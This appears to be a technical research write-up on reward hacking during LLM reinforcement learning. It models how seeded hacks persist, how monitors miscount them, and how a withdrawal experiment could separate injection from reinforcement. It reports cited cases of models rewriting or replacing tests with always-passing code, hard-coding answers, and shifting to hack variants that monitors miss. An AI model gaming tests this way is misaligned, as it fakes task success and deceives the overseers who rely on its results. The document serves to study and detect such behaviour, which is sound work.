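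Distinguishing the predictions takes longer than the table suggests because the number of hacks varies by chance. With 40 hacks expected in a batch, the actual number varies by about six either way, so one update isn't enough to distinguish 42 from 48. Ten updates after a withdrawal, the predictions are 22 and 4, which are easy to tell apart.

### How hard a demonstration pulls

The size of ε depends mostly on how the demonstrations enter training. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou et al., 2025) rewrites the SFT gradient as a policy gradient. The reward is 1 if the response matches the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise, and the weight is one divided by the model's probability of that response. A response that the model produces once in 10,000 tries therefore has a weight of 10,000.

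The weight of 10,000 makes up for how rarely the model would have sampled the response. On-policy training would need about 10,000 rollouts to get the same push, and on average one of them would be the hack. Since ε compares one demonstration with one on-policy hack, the rarity cancels and the weight does not make ε 10,000.

The remaining factor is the weight on each example, which is 1 for an SFT demonstration and the advantage for an on-policy hack. If the two losses count equally, ε is 1 divided by the advantage, so it rises as the model learns to pass. In a group of eight, ε is about 0.4 when only the hack passes (an advantage of 2.65) and 2.6 when seven of the eight pass (an advantage of 0.38).

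Demonstrations inside GRPO groups have a different effect, because GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under whatever produced it. For a demonstration, the probability under its source is usually unavailable, so Yan and colleagues set it to 1. *MOER* (2026), a later method for mixing expert and on-policy rollouts, describes this as standard practice. The ratio then equals the current model's probability for the token, so the demonstration has little effect on tokens that the model finds unlikely.

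Yan and colleagues noticed that training reinforced the parts of a demonstration that the model would probably have written anyway, but not the unfamiliar parts. They corrected for this by replacing the ratio x with x/(x + 0.1), which gives unlikely tokens more weight. The next table, derived from their formulas, gives the upward push on a demonstrated token's logit before multiplying by the advantage. On the first update after sampling, an on-policy token gets the push shown in the SFT column.

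| Model's probability for the token | SFT | GRPO group | GRPO group, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Many hacks depend on one unlikely decision, such as opening the test file instead of the program. If the model gives that decision a probability of 1%, a demonstration in a GRPO group pushes the model toward it about a hundredth as strongly as an on-policy hack with the same advantage would, or about a twelfth as strongly with the reweighting. So the same ten demonstrations could have an ε of 0.01 or 1, depending on one line of the training code.

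Wu and colleagues changed SFT in the opposite direction by multiplying each token's loss by the model's probability for it, which turns the SFT column into the plain GRPO column. They wanted to avoid the unstable gradients that very unlikely tokens cause. For one small model, their method raised average accuracy on math benchmarks by 15.7 points, compared with 2.1 for ordinary SFT. A team that adopted it would also train less strongly on any hacks in its demonstrations, at least while the model gives those hacks low probability.

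Creswell and colleagues suggest a direct way to measure ε. Contact tracers follow a group of travelers at one stage of an outbreak and count how many people they infect. This gives εR, and the daily counts can then be used to separate ε from R. The equivalent is easier for a model, because an engineer can copy a checkpoint, train one copy briefly with the demonstrations and another without them, and compare their hack rates. The result holds only for that checkpoint, because the advantages and token probabilities change as training continues.

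### No parents and no recovery

The equation for h_{t+1} looks like an epidemic, but two facts about epidemics that epidemiologists rely on are false for training.

The import-share formula works because each local case has exactly one infector. Contact tracers sometimes estimate R separately for travelers and locals, which requires knowing who infected each local case. In a training run, a hack can't be traced to a single source in this way, because each update pools the whole batch. The batch includes failures and honest solutions, which can make the hack less likely, whereas one patient can't remove another's infection. M therefore describes the hack together with its competitors in that batch.

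A model's parameters also keep a behavior until something changes them, whereas patients recover on their own. A person with measles stops being infectious within days, so the virus must keep infecting new people to hold its numbers level. If training stopped, a model that hacks in 4% of rollouts would keep doing so indefinitely, and M would be exactly one even though no hack was reinforcing any other. Showing that reward sustains the hack therefore takes a comparison with a masked run, not just an M of one. An R of 0.8 means that each case causes 0.8 new ones, but an M of 0.8 means that something, such as a KL penalty or the growth of honest solutions, is removing a fifth of the hack's odds in each generation.

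Adam moves the parameters along a running average of recent gradients, and with its usual setting each update keeps 90% of the old average. When a long, steady injection stops, the average still holds about nine updates' worth of the demonstrations' effect, most of which reaches the model over the next 20 updates. This leftover effect slows the initial fall in the hack rate, which makes the estimate of M too high. In the worked example, ten updates would be too short a wait, and a generation of one update is too short for any run that uses Adam with this setting.

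M also changes with the hack rate. Under policy-gradient training, rewarding a hack reinforces it less as it becomes rarer, so a value of M measured at 40 hacks per batch may not hold at four. Demonstrations inside GRPO groups also affect M, because they lower the advantage of the model's own hacks. A regression on data from the injection period can then underestimate how well the hack persists without demonstrations. The equation is most reliable for small changes around one plateau, and a team that wants to know what happens at hack rates far from that plateau has to take measurements at those rates.

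### Errors in the count

So far the count of hacks has been exact. In a real run it comes from a monitor, and the hardest part of monitoring is telling a hack from an honest mistake.

*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) measured this in a small office task. An agent matches orders with delivery records and sees a score for the share of orders it has completed. It can inflate the score by dropping unfinished orders from the list or by marking them complete. Kezendirane labeled each episode by replaying it, then had several monitors judge 60 episodes from an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B. All the models in the table had the same evidence, including a list of what each action changed.

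| Monitor | Hacks caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, first prompt | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second prompt | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, second prompt | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |

The rules did best because they check for exactly the two known tricks. Changing the Llama monitor's prompt only exchanged false alarms for missed hacks.

Suppose a team uses a monitor that performs like Gemini in the worked example, which caught 9 of 14 hacks and flagged one of 44 honest episodes (35 failures and nine successes). In a batch of 1,000 rollouts with 40 real hacks, it would catch about 26 hacks and raise about 22 false alarms. The total of 48 is close to the true count only because the false alarms happen to roughly offset the missed hacks. If M is 0.80 and the team stops the demonstrations, about four hacks per batch remain after ten updates.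 The monitor would catch about three of them and raise about 23 false alarms, so the flagged count would fall only from 48 to about 25, while the real count fell from 40 to about four. Fitting M to the flagged counts would therefore give 0.94 instead of 0.80.

False alarms behave like imports because they arrive at a steady rate, however many real hacks there were in the last update, and keep arriving after the injection stops. On a graph, they look like a source of hacks that the team forgot to turn off, or like leftover hacking that sustains itself at about 2%.

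If the team knows the monitor's error rates, it can correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. For hacks it is

$$\hat h = \frac{\hat p - f}{s - f}$$

where p̂ is the share of rollouts that the monitor flags, f is the share of clean rollouts it wrongly flags, and s is the share of hacks it catches. With exact error rates this recovers the 40 hacks before the withdrawal and the four after it.

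The team estimates f and s from a limited number of hand-labeled rollouts, and Lee and colleagues also provide a confidence interval that accounts for the resulting uncertainty. With 14 labeled hacks and 44 labeled clean episodes, the corrected hack rate of 4% has an interval from zero to about 11%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from f, because almost every rollout is clean. When hacks are rare, the team should label mostly clean rollouts, and it would need about 3,400 of them to estimate f to within half a percentage point. Even then, an error of half a point in f shifts the estimate by about eight hacks per batch, twice as many as remain after the withdrawal.

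The error rates can also change during the run. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against calibrating a judge on one model and applying the correction to another. The resulting error is proportional to 1/(s − f), so it is largest for weak judges. This applies within a training run because every update produces a slightly different model. As the model improves, it makes fewer honest mistakes that the monitor could wrongly flag, so the flagged count falls without any change in hacking.

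Hacks can also change into a form that the monitor doesn't count. In Kezendirane's third trick, which neither the prompts nor the rules mentioned, the agent added orders to the list and completed those, which raised its completion percentage. Gemini usually described this correctly, but it flagged none of the first five scripted examples and none of 25 more, even under a prompt that defined manipulation as anything that raises the score without real progress. If a model moved from a demonstrated hack to a variant like this after withdrawal, the monitor's counts would suggest that the hacking had died out when it had continued.

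Monitors can miss much larger changes. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B with a judge that gave extra reward for a known quirk, such as praising one's own answer. Because they had added the quirk, they could estimate when the model began to exploit it. Two monitors that looked at each training step in isolation never raised an alarm in three of the six runs where the model hacked the reward. An AI agent that could compare early and late checkpoints detected the hacking in all six, because self-praise looks like style in a single answer and is recognizable as hacking only from the change over time.

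### Fluctuations and trends

If a monitor misses the same fraction of hacks throughout training, a team can estimate M without knowing that fraction. The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers record a few dozen neurons out of many thousands and estimate how many others each firing neuron triggers.

The obvious estimate of M, the slope from regressing each count on the one before, is far too low when most cases are missing. Wilting and Priesemann (2018) showed this in *Inferring collective dynamical states from widely unobserved systems*, using a simulated network with a true value of 0.9. The slope was 0.312 when they observed 10% of the units and 0.047 when they observed 1%. Random sampling weakens the relationship between one count and the next, and longer recordings don't correct the error.

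They solved the problem by also regressing each count on the one two steps before, three steps before, and so on. If r_k is the slope at a lag of k steps, then

$$r_k = b\,M^k$$

where b depends on how much of the system the observer sees. In the 10% case, the slopes at the first three lags should be about 0.312, 0.281 and 0.253. All are far below 0.9, but each is 0.9 times the one before. Fitting an exponential curve to the slopes therefore recovers M, whatever b is. Wilting and Priesemann checked this on German measles reports, which are nearly complete, by deleting cases at random. The one-step slope collapsed, while the multistep estimate stayed at about 0.88.

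This method suits training runs for two further reasons. First, it requires only that the average observed count be a straight-line function of the true one. A monitor that catches a constant share s of hacks and wrongly flags a constant share f of other rollouts meets that condition. If h of 1,000 rollouts are hacks, it flags s·h + f·(1,000 − h) on average, and constant false alarms drop out of the estimate. Second, training counts are incomplete even with a perfect monitor, because the model's tendency to hack carries over from one update to the next, and a batch of 1,000 rollouts is only a sample from it.

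In the worked example, the multistep method could in principle separate the three explanations without changing the injection. A chance rise in the model's tendency to hack would fade over about 16 updates if M is 0.94, four if it is 0.80, and one or two if it is 0.50. *MR. Estimator, a toolbox to determine intrinsic timescales from subsampled spiking activity* describes a software package that does the fitting automatically. However, the method needs a plateau that lasts hundreds of updates, and a training run may not have one. The fluctuations in the model's tendency may also be tiny compared with the sampling noise. Deliberately changing the injection produces a much larger signal.

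A trend in the number of injected demonstrations causes a different error. Suppose M is 0.80 and ε is 1, but the number of demonstrations grows by 10% with every update, perhaps because the pipeline keeps adding successful runs to its store. The number of on-policy hacks soon grows by 10% per update as well. Dividing each count by the previous one then gives 1.10, so the hack appears to be spreading by itself, although it would disappear without the demonstrations. The equation that includes d_t still gives 0.80 if the team knows about the growth.

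The trend in ε isn't always visible in the number of demonstrations. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gradually reduces the weight of expert-guided samples during training, so that the model relies increasingly on its own exploration. A log of such a run could show ten demonstrations in every update while ε fell toward zero. If the hack rate fell too, an engineer who assumed a constant ε would attribute the drop to a low M rather than to the falling ε.

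de Heuvel, Wilting and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing spreading dynamics of subsampled systems with non-stationary external input*, studied what unrecorded changes in outside input do to the multistep method. They simulated 200 repetitions of a branching process in which the input temporarily rose to 2.6 times its usual level. The slopes no longer followed an exponential curve, so the method failed. It worked again once they had calculated the average count across all repetitions at each moment and subtracted it from every series, which removes whatever the repetitions have in common and leaves the chance differences between them.

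The direction of the error is hard to guess in advance. In an analysis of German reports of measles and norovirus that treated each year as one repetition, ignoring the seasons made the diseases look less infectious than they were. In recordings from monkeys' brains, ignoring the stimulus made activity look slightly more persistent.

For a training run, the repetitions would be runs with the same injection schedule and prompt order but different random seeds. Subtracting their average would also remove the bumps caused by batches with easily hacked prompts. De Heuvel and colleagues found that ten repetitions can be enough to avoid bias, though the estimate is noisy. The correction still worked when the schedules differed slightly, but it would not work if each run adjusted its injection to its own pass rate, as some methods do.

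### SimHack

The nearest published model is a simulator in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026). It addresses the related question of when hacking will become dominant in a run that hasn't started. *SimHack* defines the onset of hacking as the first update at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks.

Deng and colleagues first collected 325 GRPO runs on programming problems, with 33 recipes and more than 19 million rollouts. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Most runs had a loophole that let the model write its own test function and earn full reward by passing it. In the other 20, a program could earn full reward by passing only the examples in the prompt, so the model could hard-code their answers.

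The simulator ignores the model's parameters. For each prompt it tracks the probabilities of three outcomes, which are a correct solution, a hack, and anything else. At every step it draws a batch of simulated rollouts from these probabilities and then updates them. In outline, the update is

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

where S_t holds the probabilities, B_t is the batch, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The multiplicative term α strengthens or weakens tendencies that already exist, and the additive term β introduces new changes. Both depend on what happened in the batch, and an outcome on one prompt can affect all the others. Deng and colleagues fit these influences to real runs.

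The main test fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model, all with the same recipe. It then predicted the onset for eight recipes on the larger model, using only rollouts from before that model's training to set the starting probabilities. Each recipe had ten real runs for comparison.

| | SimHack | Five real runs of the same recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
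| Error in the 20th percentile of onset (pinball loss) | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The last column shows how well five real runs of a recipe predict five others. SimHack did better partly because real runs vary so much. Two sets of five runs with identical settings differed by nearly a quarter in their median onset, while SimHack can average over 100 simulated runs. Its advantage almost disappears for early onsets, which matter most to a cautious developer.

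One of the eight recipes had a low learning rate, and both methods predicted its onset with zero error. Deng and colleagues record the final step as the onset when a run never reaches 50%, so probably hardly any of that recipe's runs reached it. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the other method, and SimHack still has the lower error on six of the remaining seven recipes.

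The runs also showed that a higher hack rate before training doesn't necessarily lead to an earlier onset. Using more rollouts per prompt and starting with the easy problems both tended to make onset earlier. The team used SimHack to choose four prompt orderings that looked safe, then trained with them. Hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average than under four standard orderings. This kind of search takes little computing time, since the reference runs used about as much as three runs of the larger model.

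SimHack's update closely resembles the equation for h_{t+1}, with α in the place of M and β in the place of the demonstrations. But SimHack computes both terms from the rewards of on-policy rollouts relative to the rest of their group, and none of the runs contained demonstrations, so β does not measure injection. If every rollout in a batch gets the same reward, β is zero, but imported cases would keep arriving even then. Deng and colleagues do use β to find prompts that "seed, or kick-start" hacking on other prompts, but that hacking spreads within the run.

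The details of the model make the comparison worse. The simulator doesn't apply the update to probabilities directly. It tracks how far each outcome's logit, measured against "anything else", has moved since training began. Leaving out a smoothing term, the change is

$$\Delta_{t+1} - \Delta_t = \eta_t\,(b_t + A_t\odot\Delta_t)$$

where Δ is the movement so far, A_t and b_t are the multiplicative and additive effects of the batch, and η_t follows the learning rate. Adding a number to a logit multiplies the odds. An additive effect of 0.05 therefore raises the hack's odds relative to "anything else" by about 5%, however common the hack already is, which is what M does. And because Δ starts at zero, the multiplicative term has nothing to multiply at first, so the additive term causes all of the early growth. Someone who took b_t for injection would conclude that outside demonstrations started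 the hacking in runs that had none.

A version that measured injection would need a third term that depends on the demonstrations in each batch. The size of this term relative to the effect of an on-policy hack would estimate ε, and setting the term to zero would simulate a withdrawal. Fitting it would require reference runs with different injection schedules.

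## Experiments that separate injection from reinforcement

In a withdrawal test, engineers stop the demonstrations and continue training with the hack still rewarded. This is the most direct way to find out what sustains the hack. Searches of papers posted since mid-2025 found no published study that runs this test on a reward hack partway through reinforcement learning, though they may have missed one. Moya and colleagues came close, but their demonstrations ended before the first GRPO update. Khalifa and colleagues compared models fine-tuned with and without hacking demonstrations, but those demonstrations also ended before reinforcement learning began.

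The design that follows is therefore a proposal, specific enough for two laboratories to run separately and compare their numbers.

### Five arms

Both laboratories use the same small open model, the same programming problems in the same order, the same verifier with one known loophole, and hidden tests that supply the true reward. They inject the hack through SFT steps that alternate with GRPO updates, and every demonstration exploits the loophole. Because the demonstrations are not part of the GRPO groups, the laboratories can remove the reinforcement learning and keep the injection. Each demonstration is new, because a model learns little more from a demonstration it has memorized.

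A seeded run trains with injection for 200 updates. The laboratory then saves the model and the optimizer state and starts three arms from that copy. The unseeded and seeding-only arms start from the original model.

| Arm | Hacking demonstrations | GRPO | Reward for hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued injection | Throughout | Yes | Throughout |
| Withdrawal | Until update 200 | Yes | Throughout |
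| Unpaid | Until update 200 | Yes | Until update 200 |
| Unseeded | Never | Yes | Throughout |
| Seeding only | Throughout | No | None |

When the demonstrations stop, other training text has to replace them, or the withdrawal arm will also get fewer SFT steps. Text that the original model wrote in response to unrelated prompts is better for this than honest solutions to the same problems. Training a model on its own typical output hardly changes it, whereas honest solutions would make the hack less frequent. The unseeded arm gets the model-written text from the start.

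Even filler that looks empty can affect a model's behavior. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on examples of reasoning, then trained them with reinforcement learning on a number puzzle. As a control, they used fine-tuning examples with no reasoning. With these, Llama-3.2-3B stayed at about its usual success rate of 30% to 35%, but Qwen-2.5-3B stopped using the reasoning habits it otherwise developed.

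In the unrewarded arm, the laboratories delete hacking rollouts from training, as in the masked run. Giving hacks a reward of zero would be simpler, but each hack would then usually get a negative advantage, which would make hacking less frequent even if its rate would otherwise have stayed the same. Deletion requires a good detector, because any hack the detector misses is still rewarded.

The closest published experiment changed the reward instead of deleting hacks. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on flawed tests, without demonstrations of the hack. At about update 180, when 40% of rollouts were hacks, they made several copies of the model and continued training each with a different reward. With the flawed tests, hacking kept rising toward 65%. With complete tests, it fell to 6% within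 20 updates and later to 3%. The hack clearly responded to reward, but complete tests penalize it, so we can't infer from the drop whether it would have persisted if training had neither rewarded nor penalized it.

The team gave another copy of the model random rewards, which on average push no behavior up or down. Hacks made up only 4% to 7% of its rollouts, which suggests that this hack doesn't persist when rewards neither favor nor discourage it. However, the paper defines a hack as a rollout with a training reward of at least 0.8 and a true reward below 0.1. If the team applied that definition to the random rewards, about four fifths of the hacks would have gone uncounted because their training reward was too low, even if the model hadn't changed.

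### What each comparison isolates

The withdrawal and unrewarded arms differ only in whether hacks earn reward, so the difference in hacking between them isolates the effect of reinforcement. Hacking that holds steady in the unrewarded arm is persisting without reinforcement, and any hacking in the unseeded arm emerged spontaneously.

| Hypothesis | Continued injection | Withdrawal | Unpaid | Unseeded | Seeding only |
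|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection sustains the hack | Levels off | Falls to the unseeded rate | Falls | Near zero | Higher than with GRPO |
| Reward sustains it after seeding | Rises | Holds or rises | Lower than withdrawal | Near zero, or rises later | Lower than with GRPO |
| Neutral persistence | Rises steadily | Holds | Holds | Near zero | About the same as with GRPO |
| It emerges spontaneously and reward sustains it | Rises | Holds or rises | Lower than withdrawal | Rises | Lower than with GRPO |

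The continued-injection column may look odd, because a flat hack rate seems like the natural sign of neutral persistence. But every demonstration in this study pushes the hack up. If the rate levels off well below 100% anyway, something must be removing the hack as fast as the demonstrations add it. (The team with the steady 4% couldn't reason this way if its demonstrations included honest ones.)

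If the hack rate at update 400 is 6% in the withdrawal arm, 3% in the unrewarded arm and zero in the unseeded arm, reward accounts for half of the hacking in the withdrawal arm. The other half is neutral persistence if the unrewarded arm's hack rate has been flat. If that rate is still declining, the other half may be hacking that hasn't faded yet.

Laboratories should fix the length of every experimental arm in advance, because an early decline in misbehavior can reverse. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes two small models that could rewrite the tests for their programs. They often did so in roughly the first ten training steps, but their programs failed the rewritten tests, so this hacking earned little reward and became rarer. From about step 25, they replaced the tests with print statements that always pass, and hacking became dominant. Anyone who ended the experiment at step 20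 would have concluded that hacking was disappearing.

### Marked demonstrations

A training team can trace hacks back to its demonstrations by giving the demonstrations an arbitrary feature, such as an odd variable name in the rewritten tests.

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, traced outputs to their sources in this way, but for math solutions rather than hacks. They pretrained models from scratch on datasets with recognizable formats, then applied reinforcement learning. In their main example, nearly all outputs had the format of a single dataset before the model finished its first pass through the training questions.

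If hacks in the withdrawal arm carry the mark, they very likely descend from the demonstrations. The mark doesn't show why they persist, since a seeded hack can persist whether or not reward reinforces it. If the mark is absent, that is weak evidence that the hacks arose spontaneously, because the model may have learned the general idea from the demonstrations and developed its own version. Reinforcement learning can also change small details. In *Echo Chamber*, one model that had mixed single and double quotation marks around the notes in its code settled on one kind. Randomly assigning one of two marks to each run would guard against the possibility that one mark makes the hack easier to write.

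Researchers can also measure M without stopping the injection, by switching marks during a run. In the worked example, hacks plateau at 40 per batch. If the demonstrations switch from mark A to mark B while their number stays the same, the total stays at 40, but hacks with mark A decline because no new demonstrations of A arrive. After ten updates, about 22 hacks per batch still carry mark A if M is 0.94, and about four if M is 0.80. A withdrawal gives the same two numbers, but it also reduces the total number of hacks in each batch.

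This calculation treats the two marked hacks as separate behaviors. But the model may learn to rewrite the tests as one behavior and which name to use as another. The new demonstrations would then change the name while the old hacking continued, and the estimate of M would be too low. Comparing the estimate with the withdrawal arm would reveal the problem.

### Several doses

The withdrawal test is more informative if the laboratories repeat it with several doses, such as enough demonstrations to bring the hack rate to 1%, 4% and 15% by update 200. If the hack fades after small doses and grows after large ones, that is good evidence that its starting rate determines the outcome, as the policy-gradient equations predict. If it fades after every dose, it depended on injection at all the rates tested.

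Adding more demonstrations may change more than the hack rate. One model in *Echo Chamber* began with 62% of its outputs in the format of the OpenMathInstruct1 dataset and 28% in the format of another dataset, TinyGSM. After reinforcement learning, it wrote almost only in the TinyGSM format. When the team doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the starting mix of outputs was similar and TinyGSM solutions were still more accurate, but the OpenMathInstruct1 format became dominant after reinforcement learning and overall accuracy fell. The starting rates didn't reflect everything the extra data had changed, so laboratories should report the number of demonstrations as well as the hack rate.

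They also have to use models of the same size. With all three instruction datasets in the mix, the 150-million-parameter model converged on TinyGSM's code format, while the 1-billion-parameter model moved toward solutions in ordinary language, which had been its rarest format.

Whether a seeded behavior persists can also depend on what else the demonstrations contain. Gandhi and colleagues seeded a model with four reasoning habits. During reinforcement learning, backtracking and checking results became more common, while setting subgoals and working backward from the answer became less common. But those last two habits each persisted when the only other habit in the demonstrations was backtracking. A hack could likewise fade because of other behaviors seeded with it, which is another reason to seed it alone.

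### Replacing the reference model

The five arms use no KL penalty, so the reference model doesn't affect them. Testing whether a contaminated reference model sustains the hack requires additional runs with a penalty. After the demonstrations stop, one copy of the run continues with the contaminated reference model and another switches to a clean one. If the hack fades only in the copy with the clean model, the contaminated model was helping to sustain it.

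The best clean reference model is probably the one from the unseeded arm at the same update. The original model is also clean, but it lacks the programming skill gained in training, so the penalty would reduce that skill along with the hack.

Replacing the reference model can change training even when the old one is clean. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking*, refreshing the reference model worked better than weakening the penalty on a schedule. So a third copy should get a new but still contaminated reference model, such as one from another seeded run.

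The result applies only to the penalty weight used in that experiment. With a strong penalty, the hack may disappear because the model barely changes, as in the persona experiments of Zhao and colleagues. With a weak penalty, the run may end before replacing the reference model has any visible effect. A drop under a clean reference model also doesn't show that reward is too weak to sustain the hack without a penalty, a possibility the five arms test.

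### Defining onset

Two laboratories can look at the same graph and disagree about when hacking began. Wang and colleagues, whose judge added a bonus of up to 0.5 for a known quirk, give a definition that others can reproduce. The procedure is:

1. At each update, compute the reward gap, which is the average reward minus the average reward without the bonus.
2. Take the rollouts with a reward of at least 0.99 and compute the share that show the quirk. Skip updates with fewer than 20 such rollouts.
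3. Average both numbers over a window of five updates.
4. Find the first update at which the gap and the share both reach their thresholds. Repeat this for 12 pairs of thresholds, which combine gaps of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 with shares of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%.
5. Report the most common of the 12 answers as the onset, and the earliest and latest as a range.

In one run, where the judge favored certain closing phrases, onset was at update 91, with a range of 91 to 95. In another, where it favored a three-part format, onset was at update 301, but the range extended to 443. The hack emerged so gradually in this second run that a single pair of thresholds would have given a misleadingly exact onset.

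The definition of onset is simpler when the verifier gives 1 or 0 and accepts every correct answer. The reward gap then equals the hack rate, and the share of hacks among high-scoring rollouts equals the hack rate divided by the pass rate. With thresholds of 0.10 and 25%, onset requires that at least a tenth of all rollouts and at least a quarter of accepted ones contain the hack. A run with a steady hack rate of 4% therefore never reaches onset. For the withdrawal arm, the laboratories should instead compare the hack's odds at fixed updates, starting about 20 updates after the demonstrations stop, when the optimizer's leftover effect has mostly passed.

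Other papers use different thresholds. Deng and colleagues require half of all rollouts to hack, while Beigi and colleagues require a quarter at two evaluations in a row. Papers also define hacks differently. Deng and colleagues include failed attempts, as well as correct programs that come with tests too weak to catch errors. Neither would count under a definition that requires a hack to earn the training reward without doing the task. Laboratories should record successful hacks, failed attempts and unnecessary hacks separately, since failed attempts can rise before successful ones do.

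Pooling answers across prompts can create a trend where there is none. In the multiplication experiment of *Wrong the Same Way*, the pooled share of accepted answers that were hacks would have risen by 5.7 percentage points even if the share on each prompt had stayed the same. This is because training raises the pass rate most on prompts where few answers passed before, and hacks made up more of the accepted answers on those prompts. Computing the share for each prompt first and then averaging the shares avoids this problem.

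### Repeated runs

*Wrong the Same Way* also shows how much results can vary between runs with identical settings. In one condition, hacks made up about 13% of accepted answers before training. After training, their share in ten runs with different random seeds was 2%, 6%, 6%, 8%, 8%, 14%, 17%, 20%, 22% and 56%. Of the 120 possible sets of three runs, about half show an average increase and the rest a decrease, so a laboratory that did only three runs could report either result.

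Ten runs per arm is a reasonable minimum. Each of the ten runs with seeded misbehavior should have its own random seed from the start, because arms copied from a single checkpoint share all of its chance features. The laboratories can then compare the withdrawal and unrewarded arms within each run, which removes the differences between runs that existed before the split.

The learning rate also has to match. For a hack that worked on only one prompt, hacking fell in all ten runs at the three lowest learning rates and rose in all ten at the two highest.

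### Why a hack rate of zero isn't proof

If a model hacks in 0.1% of its rollouts, the chance that 1,000 independent rollouts contain no hacks is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. It takes about 3,000 rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the monitor catches only two thirds of hacks, the chance of finding none in 1,000 rollouts rises to 51%.

Hacks that cluster on a few prompts are even easier to miss. Suppose the overall rate is still 0.1%, but the model hacks in 10% of its rollouts on 1% of the prompts and never on the rest. A test with eight rollouts on each of 125 prompts would find no hacks 49% of the time. With one rollout on each of 1,000 prompts, it would find none 37% of the time, as before, so it's better to use many prompts than many rollouts per prompt.

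A hack that has become very rare can also return. Beigi and colleagues used 80 updates with complete tests to bring hacking down to 3%, then restored the flawed tests. Hacking reached 25% in 22 updates, compared with 164 in the original training. They had also been questioning the model about a fixed set of hacks. In more than 70% of cases, it could still recognize that the solution was wrong, predict that the tests would accept it, and explain how the trick worked. An honest model could do all three in about 15% of cases.

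The quick return may not depend on that remaining knowledge. Under the GRPO equation for a hack that is the only passing response, the hack grows from 3% to 25% about seven times as fast as from 0.1% to 25%. The remaining 3% alone could therefore account for most of the difference.

In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) found a similar pattern with leaked test questions. They gave four small models 25 billion tokens of extra pretraining. In one version of each model, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies each of a math test and a programming test. These versions did much better on the tests than the clean versions at first, but their advantage shrank to almost nothing as training continued on clean text, so the contamination seemed to have worn off.

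The team then trained both versions further on clean questions, using either SFT or GRPO, and the advantage came back. It was more than two percentage points in all but one comparison and reached four for the smallest model. The contaminated models did better only on the leaked tests after SFT, but after GRPO they also did somewhat better on similar tests that hadn't leaked.

The individual differences are small. The math test has 1,319 questions, so at an accuracy near 50% the 95% interval around a difference between two models is almost four points either way. Nearly all the differences go in the same direction, which is better evidence than any one of them. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs, so a contaminated model that happened to train well could do better on both kinds of test, as the GRPO models did. Leaked answers also differ from hacks in being correct.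 Still, the leak had stopped more than 23 billion tokens before its effect reappeared.

The withdrawal test therefore needs a final step. If the hack rate reaches zero in the withdrawal arm, the laboratories should give that model and the unseeded one the same small number of demonstrations of the hack, then continue training both with the hack rewarded. If, across ten pairs of runs, the hack appears sooner in the previously seeded model than in the unseeded one, the original seeding still had an effect that the hack rate didn't show.

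## Seeded and rare hacks that grew during training

Countdown-Code, an arithmetic testbed by Khalifa and colleagues, provides the clearest published case of a seeded hack that grew without further injection. The demonstrations that seeded the hack ended before reinforcement learning began, so any later growth had to come from training on the model's own rollouts.

### Countdown-Code

Each puzzle gives the model a few numbers and a target, such as 6, 83, 96 and 10 with a target of 57. The model has to write an expression that uses each number exactly once and equals the target. It receives two Python files, one with the puzzle and a blank for the expression and one with the test, and returns edited versions of both. It can therefore cheat by rewriting the test so that everything passes, or by changing the numbers or the target to fit its expression.

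Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. When o4-mini couldn't solve a puzzle, it occasionally tampered with the test without being asked. The team then kept only the 15,599 solutions that passed, a common way to filter such data. This removed honest failures but kept successful hacks, which made up about 1.2% of the remaining solutions (somewhat fewer than 200).

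As a baseline, the team trained eight models with GRPO and no demonstrations. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack, while the other six got better at the puzzles. The team then fine-tuned models that had not hacked on the 15,599 solutions and ran GRPO on 4,000 new puzzles, with no further injection.

All the seeded models began reinforcement learning with a hack rate near zero. The rate climbed to between 80% and 90% during training in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, and passed 96% in the final evaluation. It stayed below 20% in Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, and near zero in Llama3.1-8B.

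The 96% figure slightly overstates the hack rate under training conditions. Qwen2.5-7B hacked in 96.3% of responses when it always chose its most probable next token, but in 85.0% when it sampled tokens according to their probabilities, as models do when they generate rollouts. If the rate started at 1.2%, the same as in the demonstrations, the hack's odds still grew more than 450-fold without injection. Honest success fell at the same time in both models, so hacking replaced solutions they could already find.

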